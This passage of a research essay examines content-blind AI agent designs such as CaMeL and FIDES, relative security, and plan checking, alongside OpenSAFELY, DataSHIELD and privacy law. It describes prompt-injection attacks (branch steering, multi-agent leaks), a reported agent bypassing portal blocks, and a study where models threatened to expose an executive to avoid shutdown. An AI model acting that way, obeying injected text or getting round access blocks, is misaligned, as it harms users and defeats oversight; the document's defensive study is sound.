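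FIDES replaces a result with a variable only if showing it would make the planner's input less trusted or more secret than it already is. The planner might therefore see an email's arrival time but a variable in place of its text. It can open the variable, but then every later decision counts as untrusted.

FIDES enforces two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced that choice, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it.

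The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted set of answers, such as yes or no. For example, a user may want the agent to create a calendar event if any of the last three emails proposes a meeting. The planner asks whether one does and, if the answer is yes, passes the meeting's details to the calendar in a variable it doesn't read. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit a new instruction into a yes or no, so a policy may let the planner act on the answer.

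Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs.

| System | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
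| FIDES without policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies alone stopped the attacks, but they made the ordinary agent nearly useless in Slack, because one untrusted message could block most later actions. Hiding the messages more than doubled the success rate there, but FIDES still completed only about half as many bank and Slack tasks as the unprotected agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that used the variables more skilfully, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 points to 16.

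The zeros in the last column depend partly on how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a trusted field. A hospital would have to decide which fields to trust without a list of attacks to work from. They also left out attacks that changed the wording of a text but not the agent's actions, though a falsified summary can also do harm.

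### Tasks whose steps are in the text

Some tasks don't fit a planner that can't read the data. Let $[\![t]\!](d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete task $t$ when the data are $d$, and let $D$ be the set of possible data. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} [\![t]\!](d) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that some single sequence works whatever the data contain. Sending Bob his document is data-independent in this sense, since the steps are the same whichever document he wanted. By their classification, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are not. Most of these are in the bank and Slack, where they make up over 40% of the tasks.

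Many bank tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A planner that can't read the file has no instructions to follow, but one that reads it lets the file's author choose the agent's actions. FIDES blocks most of these tasks, as Costa and colleagues intended. Its labels don't distinguish real bills from forged ones, so the user has to decide whether to trust the file.

One task of this sort succeeded by accident. The user had asked the agent to change the account's password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see amounts and dates, which FIDES treated as trusted, but not the descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious without opening its description and changed the password. This broke no rule, but a careful person would have read the description first.

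### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

A planner can prepare for different situations by writing a program with branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots and clicking. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every action, but in their version of CaMeL, the planner writes the whole program before any model has seen the screen. As the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another quarantined call answers yes-or-no questions such as "is a cookie banner visible?" The interpreter uses the answers to select a branch.

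The screen-operating plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in a typical CaMeL plan for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each screen-operating plan consisted of fallback steps that didn't run.

The paper tests the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected agent solved 31 on its first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. The paper also reports a 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS, but this seems to compare three attempts with one. On its own, UI-TARS solved 60 of the 339 tasks that software can score. With the protection and a larger model as the planner, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. In practice, someone would have to work out which of the three attempts had succeeded.

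If a program has branches, an attacker can use false information to lead it down one that the planner wrote for another situation. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering* and demonstrated it with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. The program's routine for dismissing such notices clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's website. Extra checks, such as asking a second model to look at the screen, didn't reliably prevent this. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because a click can do almost anything, depending on what is under the pointer, whereas the name of a tool like `send_email` describes its effect.

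### Messages between agents

CaMeL treats its user's request as trusted, but in a system of several agents, an agent's "user" may be another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and had a quarantined model summarise them. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction, which the notification agent's planner read as part of its user's request. The notification agent sent the applicants' details to an outside address, although all three agents were running CaMeL and the other two had followed their original plans.

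They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, every system of this form has the same weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy is to split each message between agents into instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and values, which the receiving planner can use but can't read. The interpreter enforces this split. In their tests, this stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded, but lowered success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, or less than one point for the two strongest models. Most of the failed tasks failed because a planner had fixed its plan before seeing the data and, for example, couldn't add a step when a result showed that one was missing.

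### Checking a plan before it runs

A plan written in advance also has an advantage, which is that software can examine it before anything happens. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's program into a finite-state machine, with a state for each point in the program and a transition for each possible next step. A model checker, a tool that examines every possible path through such a machine, then tests it against rules in temporal logic. In this notation **AG** means "always, on every path" and **AF** means "eventually, on every path". One rule says that the agent may never send a direct message to an address from an untrusted source:

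$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send\_direct\_message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient\_trusted}).$$

In their example, the plan has a quarantined model find Bob's email address in a chat channel, which breaks the rule. The checker reports the path where this happens, and the planner uses the report to repair the plan. Alice's program would break a similar rule for email. A version that looked Bob up in her contacts would pass if the rule's author trusted the contacts.

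Temporal rules can also require something to happen. In a computer-security office, one rule might say that whenever the agent opens an incident ticket, it must eventually resolve the ticket or pass it to a specialist:

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{create\_ticket} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{resolve} \lor \text{escalate})).$$

CaMeL's own policies can't easily express this, because they check one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for such an office. The checker caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result doesn't show how often a planner would write such plans.

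The checker could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo's tools. The other six depend on facts available only while the program runs. On its own, the checker completed 51 of the 97 tasks, two more than CaMeL, but this is not an improvement because it let through nine plans that CaMeL stopped, mostly because CaMeL had information about who was allowed to read a file. CaMeL's checks therefore still have to run after the checker.

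### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger's email can then cause the agent to reveal private data. Noninterference forbids this, even though Alice wants it to happen. She could write a policy listing what the agent may release, but she would need a new one for every task.

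Dongol uses a different standard, *relative security*, which Dongol and other researchers first developed for processors that run instructions before knowing whether a program needs them. For agents, the standard compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same software for allowing or refusing tool calls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Let $O_a(s)$ be what an attacker observes when the real agent holds secret data $s$ and the attacker sends it text $a$. Let $V_b(s)$ be what the attacker observes from the reference agent after sending text $b$. In simplified form, the real agent is relatively secure if, for every $a$, $s$ and $s'$,

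$$O_a(s) \neq O_a(s') \;\Rightarrow\; V_b(s) \neq V_b(s') \text{ for some } b.$$

Under this test, an injected instruction may let an attacker tell two secrets apart only if some text would also let the attacker tell them apart with the reference agent, without any injection. An email that says "send your calendar" passes, because a stranger could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the email also makes the agent send a password reset code from another task, it fails, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

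The words "for some $b$" make the definition weaker than it looks. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess Alice's four-digit code and replies only "right" or "wrong". For any two codes, some guess distinguishes them, so an agent still counts as relatively secure if an injection makes it send the entire code. The reference agent would have answered only one guess. Dongol also defines a stricter version, which fixes the reference agent's input without regard to the secret, and this agent does not satisfy it.

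Dongol's paper gives verdicts on 25 small example agents, with proofs in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Three of the examples use the dual-model pattern.

| Agent | What the plan does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Without tags | Shows the quarantined model Alice's private notes and a stranger's email, asks it for a reply, and sends the reply to the stranger | Leaks |
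| With tags | The same, but the software refuses to send anything computed from the notes | Secure |
| With tags and a branch | Sends the stranger 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks |

In the untagged agent, a harmless reply depends only on the email, but an injected instruction can make the quarantined model quote the notes. Tags prevent this, however the quarantined model behaves, by blocking every reply. Harmless replies are blocked too because the software can't detect whether a reply used the notes. The protection fails if the stranger can see the contents of blocked replies, for example in an error log.

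The branching agent leaks because the tag check lets the public constants 1 and 0 through. An injected instruction can make the quarantined model's answer depend on a fact in the notes, and the stranger learns that fact from the number. CaMeL's strict mode, which Dongol doesn't model, is meant to prevent this leak by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these dependencies. Suppose a program sets `x` to 0 and changes it to 1 if an untrusted answer is yes. If the answer is no, `x` stays 0 and can keep its trusted label, even though its value reveals the answer.

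Dongol also proves that every plan is relatively secure if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could call. But an agent that has to answer an email after reading it would lose the tool it needs. This doesn't violate relative security, since the reference agent loses the same tool. Software that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure, so a designer has to test usefulness separately.

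Asking Alice for approval can preserve some of that usefulness, but its safety depends on what she approves. If she approves "one message", an injected instruction can make the agent use up that approval first by sending her private data. Approving the exact reply stops the agent from sending anything else, though an attacker who can time the reply may still learn whether some secret matches it.

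### Where the proofs stop

The proofs concern leaks, so they don't cover an injected instruction that deletes Alice's files without revealing anything. They also don't cover multi-agent systems, or ordinary agents that choose each step after reading the last result, because these have no fixed plan to give the reference agent. Finally, they exclude tools whose replies depend on the agent's query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

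The theorem about withdrawing tools assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. Whether a real model obeys could depend on a secret it has read or on whether the software refused its last request. The basic version also doesn't treat a difference in the number of messages as a leak, although a real recipient could count them.

The proofs assume the plan is correct. If the planner misunderstood Alice and wrote a program that sends Bob her tax return, the reference agent would send it too, so the agent would still be relatively secure.

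## Analysts who work on medical and official records they cannot see

Human analysts already work under much the same restrictions as a content-blind planner. They write programs for health, tax and employment records that they aren't allowed to open, and trusted software or staff run the programs. One of the best-documented examples is OpenSAFELY, which a team at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute started in 2020 to study Covid-19 in the records of England's general practitioners (GPs).

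### Sending the code to the records

English GPs keep most of their patients' records with two companies, TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS). Earlier plans to copy GP records into a central database caused such alarm that three million people opted out, according to the Bennett Institute (2025). Replacing names with codes wouldn't have solved the problem, because someone with a full set of coded records could find a celebrity's by searching for facts that are already public (OpenSAFELY documentation). So the records stay in the companies' data centres, and researchers run their code there.

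Suppose a researcher wants to know when each adult last received an asthma inhaler. She looks up the tables and columns in a published schema and writes a program in the platform's query language, which might begin like this:

```
dataset = create_dataset()
dataset.define_population(patients.age_on("2026-01-01") >= 18)
inhalers = medications.where(
    medications.dmd_code.is_in(inhaler_codes))
dataset.last_inhaler = inhalers.sort_by(
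    medications.date).last_for_patient().date
```

Here `inhaler_codes` is a *codelist*, a list of the codes that doctors' systems use for a drug or condition. Researchers compile these lists and share them publicly. A codelist serves the same purpose as a note to the hospital's planner that 1 means positive.

She tests the program on her own computer with dummy data, which the software generates at random. The dummy data has the same structure as the real data, but OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* warns that it is not a faithful recreation. Once the program works, she puts it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and submits it. The platform translates the query for each company's database, as a second Bennett Institute (2025) article explains, and runs it there. A public website logs every run. She can keep the code private while she develops it, but must publish it when she shares her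 results.

She can then view tables, graphs and log files on a remote desktop inside the secure environment. To take any out, she has to explain what each file shows, and two trained people independently approve it, reject it or ask for changes. They finish most requests in less than seven days.

The researcher passes the swapping test while she writes the program, because the random dummy data would be the same whoever the patients were. She fails it once the program has run, because the tables and logs on her screen depend on the real rows. She sees these outputs before the checkers do, so privacy at that stage depends on showing her only aggregates, vetting her in advance and recording what she runs.

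The checkers could also miss a differencing attack if each table looks harmless by itself. A common precaution is to round every count to the nearest five. The neighbour who got 17 and 16 from the New York Hospital would then get 15 both times and learn nothing about patient 412. But if the true counts were 18 and 17, she would get 20 and 15, and could tell that he is positive.

### What OpenSAFELY has done and what is hard about it

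In *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY* (2020), Williamson and colleagues analysed the records of 17,278,392 adults, of whom 10,926 had died of Covid-19. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and deprivation, the risk of death was 59% higher for men than for women. It was 48% higher for Black people and 45% higher for South Asian people than for white people. The question suited analysts who could not see the records, because doctors record age, sex and common illnesses in well-known codes, and the answer consists of averages over millions of people.

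OpenSAFELY has given researchers access to data on around 58 million people, according to NIHR ARC Oxford and Thames Valley's *Unlocking the value of health data in the midst of a pandemic*. It covered fewer in January 2026, when research on Optum's records was on hold until Optum and NHS England, the public body that controls the service, agreed on funding. The service was limited to Covid-19 at first, but a 2025 government direction allows research on any health topic. By January 2026, over 80% of practices had agreed to activate the wider service, according to the oversight board's notes (OpenSAFELY, 2026).

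The wider service is still a pilot. LMC's *OpenSAFELY data extraction* says it will run until 31 March 2027. NHS England must consult the doctors' professional bodies on each study and now charges project teams £25,000. In August 2026, its advisory group supported a study of a bowel cancer test and a set of public health indicators for local councils, according to NHS England's *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026).

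New users have a lot to learn, so OpenSAFELY pairs them with experienced researchers. At a meeting in June 2023, one participant raised a harder problem, saying that patient data is messy and that researchers need to look at individual events to judge its quality (RSE TRE Community, *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes*, 2023). The reply was that the platform provides dummy data rather than realistic synthetic records, and relies on carefully chosen codelists.

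That helps with drugs and diagnoses, but not with every data error. Suppose some practices had typed heights into the box for weight. The dummy data wouldn't contain this mistake. The researcher could count the adults recorded as weighing more than 250 kilograms or less than 30, but a height of 170 centimetres would pass as a weight of 170 kilograms. She would have to suspect the problem before she could write a check that finds it.

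### Combining hospitals without combining their records

OpenSAFELY runs the whole analysis where the records are. DataSHIELD, free software that medical researchers have developed since about 2010, lets an analyst work interactively with data held at several sites. The analyst types commands in R, a statistical programming language, and each site runs them on its own data and returns only aggregate results. The EU Child Cohort Network uses DataSHIELD to study children in several countries together.

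Suppose three hospitals want to estimate how age, sex and blood pressure affect the chance of a heart attack. The analyst's computer starts with a guess $\beta$ for the strength of each effect. Hospital $k$ uses its own patients to calculate how the guess should change, $s_k$, and how sharply its data determine the answer, $I_k$. The computer adds these up and improves the guess:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta + \Big(\sum_k I_k\Big)^{-1} \sum_k s_k.$$

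It sends the new guess to the hospitals and repeats the process until the numbers stop changing. The final answer is the same as if all the patients had been in one table, because a sum over all patients equals the sum of the hospitals' sums. With three predictors and a constant, each hospital returns 14 different numbers per round, however many patients it has.

Unlike OpenSAFELY's users, the analyst gets results within moments, because software checks each one. By default, it blocks tables that contain groups of one or two people. But here too, harmless-looking aggregates can be combined to reveal hidden data. Huth and colleagues showed in 2023 that a user can work out a hidden column by creating columns of known numbers on a site's server and asking how each one varies with the hidden column. Each answer gives an equation with one unknown per patient, so for 1,000 patients about 1,000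 answers are enough. A site can prevent this by removing the functions that the attack needs, though honest researchers also use them.

### Trying an analysis on synthetic records first

Statistical offices instead publish synthetic records that imitate the real ones, so analysts can develop their programs without seeing the confidential data. A *validation server* then runs the finished program on the confidential data, and the analyst receives the results after a privacy check. For about a decade, until 2022, Cornell University hosted synthetic versions of the US Census Bureau's data on households and businesses, and the Bureau's staff ran researchers' programs on the originals.

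OpenSAFELY's dummy data only shows whether a program runs. Good synthetic data also gives the analyst a rough idea of the answer and can reveal a strange distribution, because its makers fitted it to the real rows. For the same reason, it needs privacy protection of its own. It can also mislead. If the makers didn't preserve the link between education and pay among part-time workers, the analyst may find no link and drop a good question before the validation step.

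A *verification server* reports only how closely the synthetic result agrees with the real one, for example whether both have the same sign. Both kinds of server take a lot of staff time if people check every output. The Urban Institute, working with the US tax authority, has therefore built a prototype that would check programs automatically and add noise under differential privacy. It is not yet a service that any economist can use. PIMENTO similarly looks for a low-noise query on a synthetic copy, then runs it on the real hospital notes.

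### Hiding the answer from physicists

Physicists also work blind, but they do it to keep their own expectations from biasing the result. In *Blind analysis: Hide results to seek the truth* (2015), the social scientist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter describe how analysts tend to look for mistakes when a result surprises them and stop looking when it matches their expectations. This pushes results towards the expected answer, even if the analysts are honest.

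In a blind analysis, software changes or hides part of the data so that the analysts can't tell what the answer is while they decide which data to exclude and which corrections to apply. The software might add a secret number to every measurement or shuffle the labels on the treatment groups. Once the analysts have made their decisions, they lift the blind and publish whatever result they get. In the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, people outside the team set the main clock to a slightly wrong frequency and kept the exact value secret until the team had finished its analysis in 2021.

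Hiding only the result from analysts provides no privacy, since they may still read every record. Withholding the records doesn't by itself prevent bias. Suppose a doctor expects few admissions in March. The planner's first query counts everyone who spent a night in the hospital that month, and the number is higher than she expected. She asks for a different definition, gets the number of people who arrived in March, and stops there. The doctor chose the method by its result, even though the planner never saw a row.

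The Bennett Institute says that developing code on dummy data makes OpenSAFELY researchers decide more of the method in advance, which discourages midway changes that could bias the findings. Researchers can still see the real results, revise the code and run it again, but the public log shows how often they did. A content-blind agent could offer stronger protection against this bias if the executor withheld the count from the real data until the doctor had approved the definition.

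### Language models as analysts

A language model could use much of what an OpenSAFELY researcher uses. Anyone can get the schema, the dummy data and a tutorial without applying, so an outside company's model could write and debug a program without receiving any patient's record. Working with the results would be harder, because they are in the secure environment and the model could see them only after two people had released them. An agent that repairs its query after each result might wait days between attempts, and one that sent hundreds of tables for approval would overwhelm the checkers.

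Most recent work on replacing the human analyst is research prototypes. LAFA, the planner for data held on people's own devices, dates from October 2025, and Ji and colleagues didn't deploy it with real users. The design assumes that each device holds one record, with the same fields on every device. It also assumes that the devices and server follow the protocol, even if they could be used to infer private information from the data they receive. Hospitals are harder because each has many records and fills them in its own way.

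In *Privacy-Preserving EHR Transformation with Mathematical Guarantees*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) find methods that hide the records from everyone too restrictive for everyday clinical research, though they accept that such methods suit many purposes. Engineers need to see tables to find missing readings and times that don't line up, and doctors need to judge whether a group of patients makes medical sense. Their system therefore produces altered intensive-care tables that staff can inspect. It runs every night on the hospital's own computers and preserves each column's average and spread.

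SciencePal, an AI research assistant, helped with the design by suggesting ways to alter the data, and people then tried to prove them safe or break them. One suggestion preserved nearly all the statistics but was easy to reverse, so the team kept it only as a warning. Even large changes left some columns open to reconstruction. For a few high-risk variables, including heart rate and glucose, the team also had to mix readings from different times in each patient's stay. A simple reconstruction then failed almost completely. The mathematical guarantee is that a specified kind of attacker can't recover the exact values, but a close estimate of someone's glucose may be just as revealing.

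An instruction alone is not enough to keep an agent away from hidden data. Armitage (2026) reports in *Physicians for AI Safety* that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in June 2026 bypassed repeated blocks on an Australian government statistics portal and retrieved non-public information, though apparently no personal data.

### Names, codes and the law

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, applies to most hospitals, doctors and insurers, and to companies that handle patient information for them. It doesn't restrict *de-identified* data, which a hospital can produce in two ways. Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not know that what remains could identify someone. The list includes names, record numbers, dates more exact than a year and most places smaller than a state, and all ages above 89 must be grouped together. Under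 the second, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small.

HIPAA also lets a hospital give each de-identified record a placeholder code so that it can identify the patient later, but the hospital can't derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how to reverse it. It can use a random symbol such as P7, but not a scrambled version of the patient's record number, even if the scrambling is hard to undo.

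The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers information about identifiable people. It calls data *pseudonymised* if linking it to a person requires extra information stored separately, such as the list of what each placeholder stands for. The data is still personal for a hospital that keeps the list. It was less clear whether it is personal for a company that receives only the placeholders.

The EU's Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. People complained that the agency hadn't told them it would share the comments, and the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) agreed. A lower court annulled the supervisor's decision, but the Court of Justice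 overturned that judgment and sent the case back.

The Court made three main findings, as the Court of Justice of the EU's *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025) sets out:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, so the supervisor didn't have to examine each comment's content, purpose and effects to establish this.
- Pseudonymised data isn't personal data in every case and for everyone. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
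- The agency still had to tell people who would receive their comments. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them.

The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR's corresponding provisions are nearly identical. The Court didn't find that Deloitte was unable to identify anyone. The Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the data is not personal in Deloitte's hands only if the firm cannot lift the pseudonymisation.

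### What this means for an outside model

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of European data protection regulators, largely rules out something the judgment seems to allow, which is for a hospital to send masked records to a model company as anonymous data. If a company processes data on a hospital's behalf, the question is whether the hospital can identify the patients. It can, so the data is personal for the company too. The company is then a processor, with its own legal duties and a contract that limits it to the hospital's instructions.

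Data may be anonymous for a recipient that decides for itself how to use it, such as an independent research institute. The argument for anonymity is therefore strongest when a company is free to use a hospital's records for its own purposes, which is what the hospital most wants to prevent. A promise not to re-identify anyone isn't enough, because the EDPB accepts such contracts only as a supplement to technical measures. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification easier.

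The draft applies the same reasoning to totals. In one example, a company pays its six engineers a total of €550,000 a year, and an internal report lists the annual cost of a team of five of them as €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. One EDPB test for such inferences is to produce the output twice, with and without one person's records, and see whether the inference about that person still works. Differential privacy uses almost the same comparison.

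For the hospital, the position is roughly this:

| What it sends | HIPAA | GDPR, on the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A schema and codes copied from a manual | Not patient information | Not personal data |
| "Ages 0 to 104", calculated from the rows | Fails Safe Harbor | Personal if someone could tell who is 104 |
| A count of 17 | Normally de-identified | Normally anonymous, unless other figures single somebody out |
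| Patient rows with random codes for names | De-identified only if the other identifiers are gone too | Personal for the hospital and for a company acting on its behalf |
| A question that names a patient | Patient information | Personal data |

Masking a question about a whole group, such as how many patients tested positive, changes little legally because the question isn't about an identifiable person. Masking matters more when a doctor asks about one patient. "What dose does [NAME_1], admitted on 3 May, take?" still contains an exact date, so it fails Safe Harbor. Under the GDPR, the question is still personal data for the hospital, which has to tell patients what kinds of company receive their data. A hospital that can't stop staff from typing such questions needs a suitable contract with the model company, even if its software never sends a row of data.

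The European rules may still change. Consultation on the draft ended on 30 October 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB had opposed a proposal to write parts of *EDPS v SRB* into the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' governments also agreed in October to keep the existing definition, but they still had to negotiate the final text.

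## Does hiding the data make an agent safer?

A hospital can follow the law on personal data and still run an unsafe agent, because an agent can do harm through its actions as well as through what it reveals. The argument that hiding the data helps with both problems rests on five premises:

1. An agent can't exploit particulars that it never learns.
2. The structure it does see doesn't give those particulars back.
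3. Someone can check its plan before the plan runs.
4. The task doesn't need the agent's own judgement of the content.
5. The restriction will last.

Three invented requests help to test them.

- A doctor asks which patients take more than 250 micrograms a day of digoxin, a heart drug that becomes poisonous not far above its useful dose. The table is `Prescriptions(pid, drug, ward, daily_dose_mcg)`.
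- A manager asks for a 3% pay rise for everyone in grade 4. The table is `Employees(eid, grade, sick_days, pay, bank_account)`.
- A school wants each new report of abuse to go to the teacher in charge of the child's year, with the most urgent first. The tables are `Reports(rid, child_id, year_group, received, text)` and `Teachers(tid, year_group, email)`.

### Harm without knowing the victim

An agent that reads a mailbox may find information it can use against a particular person. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in a simulated firm whose emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Many of the models threatened to expose him. A model given only the mailbox's schema would have had no information about the affair.

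But a blind author can write a program that reads values, so a planner can pick out its victims by description:

```
UPDATE Employees SET pay = pay * 0.97
WHERE sick_days > 30;
```

A planner that never sees the data can still write a program that cuts the pay of everyone who has been seriously ill, without learning who they are. It could also write blackmail in advance, as a program that has a second model search an executive's mail for secrets and paste any it finds into a threatening letter.

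Hiding the data therefore protects against harms that an agent could only think of after reading it, but not against harms it can describe beforehand. This protection is still useful, because an agent that sees the data can exploit an opportunity nobody foresaw, while a planner that can't see it has to write the condition, the target and the action into a program that other people can read.

### What the structure gives back

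The premise holds for a view that passes the swapping test, but it gets weaker with each range, count or result that software derives from the rows. For example, if the description of Prescriptions includes a largest dose of 2,000 micrograms, the planner learns that somebody may have been poisoned. Symbols don't reliably prevent such inferences, since an adversary who saw PlanTwin's descriptions picked the right file out of 15 in 94% of trials.

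*Fairness through unawareness*, an older attempt to prevent harm by hiding data, went wrong for a related reason. It assumes that software can't discriminate by race or sex if it never receives them. Suppose a lender deletes race from its files and has 1,000 applicants in each of two postcodes. In the first, 900 are Black, and in the second, 100 are. If the lender refuses everyone in the first postcode, it turns down 90% of its Black applicants and 10% of the others. The postcode is a *proxy*, a visible attribute that carries much of the information in the hidden one.

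Proxies can do harm without anyone intending it. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported on software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software didn't receive patients' race, and it used their predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that without this disparity, 46.5% of the patients who got extra help would have been Black, instead of 17.7%.

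The same can happen with a content-blind planner. If it is asked to reward reliable staff, it might give a bonus to everyone with fewer than five sick days. That would exclude many disabled employees, although no column records disability. The planner can't discover this because it can't compare disabled employees with the rest. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias only because they had the patients' race. Someone with access to the sensitive attribute therefore has to test the program, which is a reason to keep such data available to an auditor even when the planner can't have it.

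### What a checker can prove

For the manager's request, a good planner would write:

```
UPDATE Employees SET pay = pay * 1.03
WHERE grade = 4;
```

From this text alone, software can work out each employee's new pay:

$$\mathrm{pay}' = \begin{cases} 1.03 \times \mathrm{pay} & \text{if grade} = 4,\\ \mathrm{pay} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the schema rules out negative pay, nobody's pay falls. Nobody outside grade 4 gets a rise, and no bank account changes. This holds whatever the rows contain, even if the planner can't be trusted. The same check would reject the pay cut for sick employees. CaMeL's guarantees are similar, since they concern where values come from and who may read them.

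The total cost of the pay rise depends on the rows, but the planner doesn't need to see them. The executor can run the update provisionally, compare the new wage bill with the budget, and undo the change if the bill is over budget.

Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no software can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Software can check more in a restricted language. For example, it can always decide whether two queries are equivalent if they only select rows by equality and join tables, but no algorithm can do this for the full relational algebra, the mathematical core of SQL. A designer therefore has to choose particular rules and keep the planner's language simple enough for software to check them.

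Purpose is harder, because it often isn't in the program at all. Consider this query:

```
SELECT eid FROM Employees WHERE sick_days > 30;
```

The query is the same whether the manager wants to help these people return to work or dismiss them. If the manager typed 30% instead of 3%, a checker that compares the plan with the request will approve the wrong rise. Catching either problem requires someone who knows what the company is trying to do.

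### When somebody has to read the data

Suppose one ward enters digoxin doses in milligrams in a column meant for micrograms. A patient on 500 micrograms appears as 0.5. The doctor's query for doses above 250 misses him, and nothing about the resulting list looks wrong. A pharmacist scrolling through the column would probably notice 0.5 among the 125s and 250s.

A careful planner can catch a thousandfold error in a digoxin dose without seeing the data. From its training, it can use the fact that nobody prescribes half a microgram of digoxin to add a check that shows the doctor any dose below 10 micrograms. But a range check won't catch the error if a ward records the strength of one tablet instead of the full dose. A patient who takes two 250-microgram tablets then appears as 250, which is a normal dose. A model that can see the data would also miss this error if it read only the dose column.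 It would need the nurse's note saying "two tablets each morning".

The school's request has a worse result. One new report accuses the teacher in charge of Year 9, and the planner's program sends it to that teacher, even though every type is correct and the program does exactly what the school asked.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* (2004) explains what went wrong. It holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not only on whether it stays secret. A norm specifies five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. A child's report may go from the school's reporting system to the head of year, in confidence, so that the school can protect the child. The Year 9 report fits that description, except that the head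 of year who receives it is also the person it accuses. A schema can record that the recipient is a head of year, but the fact that this report accuses him is in the data.

The same theory gives a good reason for withholding data. Patients tell a doctor about their health expecting the hospital to use the information to treat them. An outside model company is a new recipient, and a content-blind design keeps the patients' records from reaching it. But hiding data from the planner can't guarantee that the planner's program sends the data to the right people.

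The school could add a column, `accused_id`, and have whoever takes the report fill it in. The planner could then add a condition to its query:

```
WHERE t.year_group = r.year_group
  AND t.tid <> r.accused_id
```

The query can also fail to send a report to anyone. If the child doesn't know who the abuser is, `accused_id` is empty. In SQL, a comparison with an empty value is neither true nor false, so the query drops the row. A checker can find this mistake from the schema, which shows that the column may be empty. But if the accused person's name appears only in the report's text, somebody has to read the text. Somebody also has to read it to judge urgency, because the planner can sort reports by arrival time but can't tell which child is in immediate danger.

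The fourth premise is therefore true for the pay rise, nearly true for the dosage query if the records are good, and false for the abuse reports.

### Pressure to open the view

On BIRD, sample values raised accuracy by about two percentage points for planners that already had names and hints. For an agent that answers 1,000 questions a day, that would be about 20 more correct answers. Users complain about wrong answers but don't notice that the model's provider now receives a few real values with each question, so each small loosening looks like an improvement. A team might start with a list of codes, add sample rows, then return error messages, and finally return the results so that the model can phrase them nicely. Yuan and colleagues' report-writing system already returns results to the model. Stronger models may need the values less, which would weaken the incentive to share them, but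 there is little evidence for this.

Restrictions seem most likely to last when the people who control them don't benefit from removing them. Researchers who use OpenSAFELY might well do better work if they could browse patients' records, but they can't give themselves permission. A software vendor that controls what its agent can see and advertises the agent's accuracy has an incentive to show it more.

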